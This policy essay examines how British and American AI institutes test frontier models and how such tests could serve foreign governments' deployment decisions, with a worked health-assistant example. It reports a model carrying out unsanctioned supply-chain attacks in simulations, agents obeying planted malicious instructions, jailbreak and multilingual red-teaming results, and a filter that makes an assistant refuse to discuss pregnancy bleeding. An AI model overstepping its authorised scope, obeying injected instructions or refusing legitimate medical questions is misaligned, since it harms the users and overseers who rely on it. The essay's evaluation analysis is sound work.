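The institute has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, and the evaluation was part of that work. The evaluation mentions no outside client. It advises organisations that run computer networks to install updates, control access and keep good logs, and refers them to Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme. A ministry in another country could use the results to decide how urgently to secure its own network, but it would need other tests to decide whether to let its hospitals or police use the model.

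The April results were soon out of date. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the institute tested in May, took over the company network in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the company network could be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. A medicine stays the same until its maker applies to change it, whereas a foreign government that relied on the April results would have had to find out which version of the model it was being offered.

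### The British tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September 2026, according to a Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted by LBC. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target will later install.

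OpenAI's own safety report on the model was more favourable. The company found Astra better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

Both findings can be true, because a model may behave well in ordinary programming and badly when its task is to attack something. A tax office that wants help with its software would learn more from OpenAI's test, though it would have to trust the developer's own account. A government that wants an AI agent to probe its networks for weaknesses should worry about the institute's result. Neither test was designed for a particular buyer's use.

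The institute's access before release gave OpenAI a chance to act on any problems, but the finding became public weeks after the release, too late for a foreign government that had to decide in the first week.

### The American evaluations of Chinese models

The clearest case of someone ordering an evaluation is American. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the US centre to study and publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In September 2025 the centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results:

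- The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.
- When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, that model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.
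- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

NIST describes risks to application developers, consumers and American national security. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". American models are also foreign to a government in Brazil or Ghana. The security results could still help such a government choose between an American and a Chinese supplier, but the centre did not examine whether either would suit its needs.

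In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It used nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from school testing, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of success on a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.

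On the resulting scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public, so its comparison is harder to game. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, so it may be the better choice for a country with little money, despite the lag.

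CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the Chinese company's model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall it was about as capable as an American model from December 2025, and in cyber security it matched one from February 2026. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. The report's purpose is to assess the model and compare it with earlier American and Chinese ones, and it identifies no particular user.

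The British institute, AISI, has made similar comparisons and found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber security, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. The two institutes also jointly tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber security.

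### Who asked, and for which decision

Two other British documents have more clearly stated audiences. The AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 draws on two years of tests and makes no policy recommendations. It is meant for decision makers in the UK and around the world, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute also wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

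| Document | Who asked for it | Main readers | Decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The institute, as part of its own research | Organisations that run networks, mainly in the UK | How urgently to improve cyber security |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No outside client known; OpenAI provided access | OpenAI and the public | What limits to put on the model as an agent |
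| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1, September 2025 | The White House, through the AI Action Plan | American developers, consumers and officials | Whether to use DeepSeek or an American model |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | No separate request named; fits the AI Action Plan | No stated audience | Which model to buy for a given price; US policy towards China |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | No separate request named; fits the AI Action Plan | No stated audience | Whether to use the model, and with what safeguards |
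| Frontier AI Trends Report, December 2025 | The British institute and government | Decision makers in the UK and abroad | AI policy in general |
| Letter of 29 November 2026 | No request known; Burnham asked for its publication | The prime minister | British policy and its plans for the G20 |

None of these documents is known to have come from a foreign government's request for help deciding whether to allow, buy or restrict a model. No such request appears in the titles and summaries on AISI's blog from February 2024 to October 2026. This is limited evidence, because a government could ask in confidence and other countries' institutes publish their own work.

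The US centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support the evaluation of AI during federal procurement, according to NIST. This is the closest American parallel in AI to PEPFAR's rule because it links testing to purchasing, but it serves American agencies.

On 30 November 2026 Burnham announced that he was opening up the "capabilities and expertise" of Britain's institute to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The offer is general and does not specify what a country would have to do to get a model tested for its own use.

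### Joint tests in ten languages

Several institutes have tested models together through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, mainly to improve testing methods. The exercises include countries that develop few advanced models of their own.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes the second exercise, in early 2025. Singapore led a group that included Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The group tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards.

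The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the pattern depended on the type of harm. The tests averaged about 120 prompts for each language and type of harm, enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

The testers were cautious about comparing languages because the test itself could have caused some of the differences. They used human reviewers and an AI model to judge the answers, and the AI judge was more reliable in some languages than in others. They called for translations that fit the local culture, more thorough checks on the AI judge and clearer instructions for human reviewers. A literal translation can change what a prompt tests. For example, a question about a fraud that depends on American cheques may make little sense in a country where people pay by mobile phone.

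A third exercise, which AISI reported in July 2025, covered AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The institutes looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security. They again focused on how to run such tests, so they did not rank products in a way that would help a government choose one.

The network was still working on common methods when it met in Seoul in July 2026. Raconteur had reported in January that OpenAI and Anthropic objected to the lack of standard methods between the British and American institutes. If two institutes get different results for the same model, a third country needs to know whether the model or the method caused the difference.

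### Singapore's exercise with Asian experts

The nearest equivalent to the EMA's use of experts from target countries is a red-teaming exercise that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran in late 2024 with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Participants came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam.

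Testers looked for cultural bias in Claude, Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, a model that a Singaporean programme developed for South-East Asian languages. The in-person group included specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. They wrote prompts in English and in their own languages, and judged whether the answers repeated stereotypes about people in their own countries.

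These experts chose what to ask and decided what counted as harmful, so they had a larger role than the experts at the EMA, who comment on the work of European assessors. A tester in London might miss an insulting assumption about an Indonesian ethnic group, or not think to look for one.

Red teaming is good at finding faults but poor at measuring how common they are, because participants search for prompts that trigger faults. A regulator in Vietnam could learn from the exercise what kinds of bias to look for, but it would need a sample of ordinary questions to find out how often Vietnamese users would encounter them. The exercise was also not tied to a decision by any of the nine governments.

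### Why an English result may not carry over

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 and found that users of languages with little training data were about three times as likely to receive harmful content as users of languages with plenty. Developers have replaced both models several times, so the ratio may be quite different today. The joint test of 2025 also points to a difference between languages in later models, though newer models have since overtaken those too.

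The institutes' main evaluations provide little evidence of how safely models answer in languages other than English. None of the nine benchmarks that the US centre used for DeepSeek V4 Pro tests this. The British institute, AISI, has started to look at language in some of its work. In June 2026 it introduced a test, in five languages and in both text and speech, of whether AI systems say they are AI when users ask.

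A model's safety can also vary by task, even in English. In the US centre's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber questions. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose. A government that saw only the first result would have thought the model much more cautious than it was.

How a supplier runs a model can also affect test results. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and warned that tests through Z.ai's service or another company's could give different results, especially for security and safeguards. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. A health ministry that bought GLM-5.2 through a local company would have to find out whether that company had changed the model before relying on the American results.

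## What an AI evaluation for another state's decision would require

An institute that tests a model for a foreign government has to know which deployment decision that government is making. A deployment decision is a state's choice to allow, buy, restrict or refuse an AI system for a given use. A model that is a good choice for translating tax letters may be a bad choice for advising patients.

### Decisions that governments already make

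Governments control many uses of AI by paying for them. A ministry that buys an assistant for its clinics can set the terms of use even if the country has no AI law. Salesforce claims its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Governments also have rules for particular sectors. A medicines regulator may, for example, treat software that advises patients as a medical device and demand evidence before anyone sells it.

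China goes further and reviews models before their release. Carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, describes this review as part of a system that mixes safety with industrial strategy and political control. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers "high-impact" uses such as health care and loan decisions. Under the Act, public bodies are to prefer products that have been assessed for their effects on people's basic rights.

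In November 2026, Qatar's government reached an agreement with the United States that allows the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Someone will then have to decide which models run on those chips and who may use them.

A Korean agency could not use a British cyber test to judge whether a loan system treats applicants fairly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* explains that AI institutes mostly test what advanced models can do, rather than testing the products companies build from those models in the settings where people use them.

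### Proposals to review AI like medicines

Several people have suggested that governments review AI as they review medicines, though each was thinking of a country protecting its own population. In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology, proposed to the US Congress a regulator like the FDA that would weigh the risks and benefits of AI before large-scale deployment. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, later said in a Fox Business interview that developers should release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". Tech Jack Solutions notes that no formal rule accompanied his remark.

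The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examines in *Safe before sale* (2023) how the FDA's system for medical devices could apply to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their products. The institute thinks these models may be at least as risky as devices in the FDA's highest risk class, which includes pacemakers. Under this system, the FDA approves the developer's test plan and judges the results. *Safe before sale* also recommends that reviewers consider where a system will operate, how competent its users are, and whether people can choose not to deal with it.

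The AI Now Institute, an American research group, doubts that such a review would work for foundation models. A reviewer would have to list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might cause, which may be impossible. Its *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* concludes that the FDA's approach better suits a particular application or use, because a reviewer can check whether the product is safe and does its job.

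The two institutes disagree mainly about how much a reviewer can learn before knowing the use. A test can show that a model helps with cyber attacks, whatever product it ends up in, so some review of foundation models is worthwhile. But a ministry choosing an assistant for its clinics already has a use in mind, and in that case the AI Now Institute's argument is convincing. AI Now also complains in *Lessons from the FDA model* that AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected whether systems work. A harmless assistant that gives useless advice would still waste a health ministry's money.

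None of these proposals has an institute review a system for another country. Granados Hernández comes closer in *Britain sets AI safety standards*, arguing that governments will need an independent appraisal in the next AI crisis and that London is currently the best place to carry it out, but she does not set out a procedure for routine decisions. The two designs below, which none of these authors has proposed, adapt the FDA's and the EMA's procedures to AI.

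### A standard test that buyers require

In the simpler design, the institute applies its usual tests, and a buyer or funder pays only for systems that have passed. This copies PEPFAR's purchasing rule.

The institute would first publish its tests and the results needed to pass. A developer would submit a particular version of its model, and the institute would publish the outcome. A development bank could then require governments to spend its loans only on systems that have passed. The borrowing government would still choose among those systems, or buy none.

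One test could serve dozens of countries, none of which would need its own laboratory. Developers would also have a commercial reason to cooperate, which they often lack when access is voluntary. But that reason would be only as strong as the funder's budget, and no buyer of AI for poorer countries has the position that PEPFAR had in the market for HIV drugs.

The larger difficulty is the content of the test. Unlike a good copy of a known HIV drug, an AI assistant may work well in the United States and badly in Zambia, for example because it handles English better than Bemba, one of Zambia's main languages. If the institute's usual tests are in English, a pass gives the Zambian government little information about how well the assistant will work for people who use it in Bemba.

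A pass mark can also lead officials to buy unsuitable systems. An official choosing from a list of approved systems may assume that they are all suitable, although the institute has checked only whether they help with weapons and cyber attacks. The institute could reduce this risk by stating next to each result which uses and languages it did not test.

### An opinion at a government's request

The other design follows the EMA's. A government asks the institute for an opinion on a particular system and use, and its experts comment during the evaluation. The institute then says whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The government, not the institute, decides whether to permit deployment.

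The request would have to settle several matters before testing starts:

| The requesting government states | Why the institute needs it |
|---|---|
| The use, and the uses it will forbid | To write realistic test cases |
| Who will use the system, and their training | A nurse may notice an error that a patient would miss |
| The languages, including how people mix them | Error rates can differ widely between languages |
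| The safeguards, such as filters or human checks | The institute has to test the whole service, not only the model |
| What people would do without the system | A risk may be acceptable only if the alternative is worse |
| When it has to decide | A late opinion is of no use |

The experts from the requesting country should have more access than the EMA gives its outside experts, who start with summaries of the company's data. They would need to read the system's actual answers and help mark them, because only a fluent speaker can tell when a grammatical answer uses a word that local people understand differently. They should also write some of the test questions, since people rarely describe a pain in the words of a medical textbook.

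This takes longer and costs more than running a standard test. It also requires a government to specify what it wants, which may be hardest for the countries that most need help. An institute might have to send staff to work on the request with the ministry.

An opinion does not guarantee a quick decision either. In a survey by Miletic and colleagues, 83 per cent of companies said that after East African regulators had jointly recommended a medicine, Tanzania issued its licence within the official 90 days. None said that Kenya did. Only a few companies answered, so the percentages are rough, but both countries had the same scientific review. For AI, the ministry should agree in advance who will decide after the opinion arrives and by what date.

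### A worked example: an assistant for a health ministry

Suppose a health ministry is considering an AI assistant that answers the public's medical questions by text message. All numbers in this example are invented. The country has three languages, English and two others called Northern and Southern here. People send a million questions a year, and 2 per cent describe an emergency that needs same-day care.

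The most serious error is to reassure someone who should go to hospital. The assistant misses 3 per cent of emergencies in English, 8 per cent in Northern and 25 per cent in Southern. The nurses who answer such questions on the country's telephone line miss 10 per cent in every language.

| Language (invented figures) | Questions a year | Emergencies | Assistant misses | Nurses would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
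| English | 600,000 | 12,000 | 360 | 1,200 |
| Northern | 300,000 | 6,000 | 480 | 600 |
| Southern | 100,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,340 | 2,000 |

Overall, the assistant misses fewer emergencies than the nurses do, at 6.7 per cent. It would pass if a funder had set a maximum average miss rate of 10 per cent. But Southern speakers would be much worse off with the assistant than with the nurses. If the ministry used the assistant for English and Northern speakers and kept the nurses for Southern speakers, missed emergencies would fall to 1,040.

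The totals also depend on who uses the service. Suppose Southern speakers live furthest from clinics and send half of the million questions, while English speakers send only 200,000. The assistant would miss 3,100 emergencies and the nurses 2,000. The nurses would now have the better average, although the assistant is no worse in any language than before.

So far the example has assumed that the nurses can answer everyone. Suppose instead that they have time for only 40 per cent of the original 100,000 Southern questions, and that half of the people with an emergency who get no advice stay at home too long. The nurses would miss 80 emergencies, and 600 more people would wait too long without advice, for a total of 680. If the assistant answered every Southern question, it would miss 500. The best arrangement is to send the assistant only the questions that no nurse has time to answer. The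 nurses would then miss 80 emergencies and the assistant 300, for a total of 380.

An assistant that is worse than a nurse can therefore be worth using where there is no nurse. The value of the dapivirine ring similarly depended on whether a woman could get a better product.

False alarms limit this arrangement. Suppose the assistant wrongly sends 15 per cent of the Southern speakers who have no emergency to a clinic. If it takes only the questions that nurses cannot answer, it would cause about 8,800 unnecessary visits a year. If Southern questions rise to 500,000 and the nurses can answer no more than before, that rises to about 67,600. Clinics that could cope with 8,800 extra visits might have to turn sick people away at 67,600.

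### How many test cases the example needs

The ministry would know only the results of a test, not the true error rates. If the institute tested the assistant on 100 emergencies in Northern and it missed eight, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 4 and 15 per cent, so the assistant might be much better or clearly worse than the nurses, who miss 10 per cent. With 1,000 cases and 80 misses, the range would narrow to between 6.5 and 9.8 per cent, and even the top of it would be just below the nurses' rate.

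A thousand cases in each language is a lot of work for doctors and translators, and far more than the roughly 120 prompts for each language and type of harm in the institutes' 2025 joint test. The institute could save effort by using more cases in the languages where the decision is close and fewer in the others. In Southern, the assistant is so much worse than the nurses that 100 cases would show it.

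The comparison depends equally on the nurses' error rate, which many ministries have never measured. The institute should therefore give the same cases to a group of nurses without telling them which are emergencies.

### What the opinion would say

An opinion on the invented assistant would name the exact version of the model, together with the ministry's instructions to it and the supplier's filters. It would then give a separate conclusion for each language:

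- For English, the benefits outweigh the risks.
- For Northern, the benefits outweigh the risks by a small margin, so the ministry has to keep checking the error rate.
- For Southern, the ministry should use the assistant only for questions that no nurse can answer. It should also tell users that they are dealing with a machine and list the symptoms for which they should go straight to hospital.

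The opinion would also list what the institute had not tested. If all the test questions were written, for example, the ministry would have no evidence about voice messages.

Nurses would read a random sample of conversations each month, and hospitals would ask emergency patients whether they had used the assistant before coming in. Asking patients matters because a conversation can look satisfactory when the patient has left out an important symptom.

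The ministry would have to ask for a revision in any of these cases:

- The supplier changes the model, or someone changes the instructions or filters.
- The monthly checks suggest that the assistant misses more than 10 per cent of emergencies in Northern.
- Southern use grows beyond what the clinics can handle.
- The ministry hires enough nurses to answer all Southern questions, which removes the reason for using the assistant in that language.
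- A new disease appears whose danger signs were not in the test.

The ministry could still reject the assistant after a favourable opinion, perhaps because it would rather spend the money on nurses or does not want patients' messages on a foreign company's servers.

### Harms that cross borders

A local weighing of benefits and risks leaves out people in other countries. A health ministry might accept a model with weak safeguards because its own patients benefit, even though the model could help a criminal write malicious software that does damage anywhere. Medicines can also harm people abroad, as when poor HIV treatment produces a resistant virus that spreads to other countries, but the effect is usually slower and smaller.

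The institute could assess dangerous capabilities separately from the local balance of benefits and risks. It would set a limit on those capabilities and refuse a positive opinion to any system that exceeded it, however useful the system was to the country that asked. The tests that institutes already run for cyber and biological risks suit this purpose, because what a model can do for an attacker depends little on where the clinic is.

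The limit should apply to the danger that the ministry's decision adds. If anyone can already use the model on a public website, a health line that runs on it gives criminals almost nothing new. But if the ministry wanted the supplier to remove the safeguards or hand over a copy of a closed model, its decision would add a real risk for others.

The institute's refusal would not bind anyone, so the objection still partly holds. But the institute could at least warn other governments. One of Granados Hernández's interviewees can imagine Britain warning even China about a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon.

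### Models that anyone can download

No government can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so a negative opinion would not stop a private clinic, a teenager or a criminal from using it. For dangers such as help with weapons, only a test before release could make a difference.

A ministry can still decide what its own hospitals use and what it pays for. Many of the harms in the worked example come from official endorsement, because people trust a health line more than an unknown program. The opinion would have to cover the service as the local supplier runs it, including any changes the supplier has made to the model.

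An open-weight model has an advantage for this kind of review because the ministry can keep the tested copy and use it for years, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw the version that was tested. But if the ministry keeps an old copy, it would be responsible for fixing security faults that the developer no longer repairs.

### Frequent updates

Companies revise AI models far more often than drug makers change a tablet. If each new version needed a full review, the opinion might always be out of date.

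The institute could sort changes by their likely effect, as the FDA and the EMA do for medicines. A new model would need the full set of tests, while a correction to the list of clinic opening hours would need none. For changes in between, the institute could run the original test cases on the new version. This would cost much less than the first review, because the doctors and translators would already have written the cases. The institute should also keep some cases secret, so that a supplier cannot train the model to pass them.

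The ministry's contract would have to support this, for example by requiring the supplier to announce changes in advance and keep the tested version running until the new results are in. A small country may lack the bargaining power to get such terms alone, but several could ask together, or a funder could insist on them.

The countries would also have to agree on who reviews the changes. Miletic and colleagues report that Africa's three regional joint review procedures for medicines left later changes to each national regulator, and companies saw this as a weakness. If each ministry had to do its own assessment of every update to an AI assistant, most of the benefit of the shared review would soon be lost.

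Some small changes will have large effects that nobody predicts. For instance, a new filter against dangerous medical advice might make the assistant refuse to discuss bleeding in pregnancy. The monthly checks are therefore necessary even when the supplier reports no important changes.

### Secret findings

AI institutes keep many results secret, sometimes to protect a company's information and sometimes because the details would help attackers. The United States has become less open recently. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, and Congress began asking why in August.

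A foreign ministry that receives only a pass or a fail has to trust the institute's judgment. Parwani and colleagues use a definition of trust that fits this position, in which one party accepts being vulnerable to another's actions whether or not it can monitor them. African regulators that received only a certificate for a medicine were in much the same position.

Much of the secrecy is unnecessary for a decision about a health assistant, because the ministry does not need to know how a tester got the model to attack a network. It needs to know the version tested, the number of cases in each language, the errors and how the institute marked them. If the company objected to publication, the institute could share these with the ministry in confidence, as the EMA's procedure allows for its full reports.

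The difficulty is greater for cyber and biological risks, because the institute might be able to say only that a model had exceeded its limit, and a government that disagreed could not check the finding. A second institute with access to the same evidence could confirm the finding without publishing the evidence. If no institute will share even the test method with the requesting government, that government should give the result little weight.

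### Who would pay

An institute is funded by its own country's taxpayers. EU law allows the EMA to review medicines for other countries, and companies pay the fees. Neither the American centre's published duties nor Burnham's general offer of British help includes such an arrangement. A director who spent a year's work on another country's health line could expect to have to justify it at home.

Such work also protects people in the institute's own country. Someone in London can type a request in Kiswahili, and if a model's safeguards fail in that language, they fail in London too. Test cases from abroad may also reveal faults that English tests miss. This justifies some spending on testing in other languages, but not on measuring how well nurses in another country spot emergencies.

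Developers could pay fees to cover the rest, as drug companies do, but the AI Now Institute (2024) raises ethical concerns about reviews that rely on corporate fees. It also criticises the movement of staff between the FDA and the industry. An evaluation institute that depended on a few large developers for both money and access would have two reasons not to upset them.

It would be safer for the requesting government or a development fund to pay. The institute would then work for the people who need the answer, and developers could not withdraw the money after a bad result. A country too poor to test a system itself may not be able to pay for an opinion either, so much of the money would have to come from aid. A clear legal duty to do this work would still help, because without one the institute could drop it whenever its government's priorities change.

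### A reviewer whose government sells AI

The hardest objection to answer is that the reviewer's government may want the product to succeed abroad. The United States now has a programme for that purpose, the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump established by executive order on 23 July 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Its aims are to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on the technology of America's adversaries.

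Groups of companies, called consortia, apply to have a complete package included. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires five layers:

- chips and other infrastructure
- data systems
- AI models
- security
- applications for fields such as health care or education.

If a consortium shows that at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value is American, officials presume that the package meets the requirement for American content. American owners must normally hold at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model. The department can make exceptions, for example to include a foreign company in a package for that company's home country.

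Companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026. In November the Commerce Department named 33 consortia, led by 19 companies that include Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and other customers from what officials call a menu. The consortia can also get faster export licence reviews and help with federal financing, but selection does not bring them a contract.

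The International Trade Administration lists four considerations for choosing a package: compliance with the programme's rules, the aims of the executive order, national security and cyber security. Strong cyber security would protect a foreign buyer too, but the list does not include how accurate a health application is in the buyer's languages, or whether it would do that country's patients more good than harm. The call for proposals describes the packages as "vetted", which a health minister could easily take to mean that someone had tested the assistant for patients like theirs.

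Under the programme, a proposal also has a stronger case if it targets a market where engagement by American officials could influence a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a "country of concern". A ministry that asked the American AI institute for an opinion might therefore be hearing from American officials promoting a sale at the same time.

Both would come from the Commerce Department, which contains the institute and the centre that *National SI Center* (International Trade Administration, 2026) describes as the main national gateway for AI exports. The department also decides who can buy American chips. In the month of the Qatar deal, it issued a rule requiring licences for chip sales to five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A government that depends on such a licence may hesitate to publish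 an unfavourable opinion on an American product, even if the institute writes one.

The institute's independence is in doubt for another reason. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that the government could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. The institute has also lacked a permanent director for months. None of this shows that anyone has changed a test result, but a foreign ministry could not easily find out whether someone had.

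Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should treat the export programme as economic statecraft and not simply approve deals that companies would make anyway. That may be sensible American policy, but it would make the programme more openly political, and foreign buyers would find it harder to accept an opinion from the same department as neutral.

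Having a home industry does not by itself disqualify a reviewer. The EMA has given opinions on medicines from European companies such as Sanofi, but it does not have to promote them. The conflict also exists outside the United States. Parwani and colleagues quote a plan in which the European Patent Office says it has a strategic interest in extending its coverage by exporting European standards. Six countries outside the organisation have agreements that let companies validate a European patent without another full examination. If the European office is more generous with additional patents on existing drugs, a country that follows it may have to wait longer for cheap generics. Years of training and shared databases can make this dependence hard to reverse, which the regulation scholar Peter Drahos calls a "creeping lock-in of systems".

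A requesting government can protect itself by having its own experts write part of the test and by keeping the system's raw answers so that others can mark them again. It can also ask the institute to test American, Chinese and local products on the same cases and to settle the method before seeing any results. An institute in another country could repeat a sample of the tests. Britain has fewer AI products to sell, but its institute relies on American companies for access to their models, so a British opinion would also be subject to pressure.

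The export programme's next phase would give buyers a chance to use these protections. From 30 November 2026, companies were due to be able to apply with a package for a single foreign deal, without offering all five layers. The buyer and the use are clear from the start of such a deal, so a health ministry could refuse to sign until a reviewer outside the Commerce Department had tested the assistant in the languages its patients speak.
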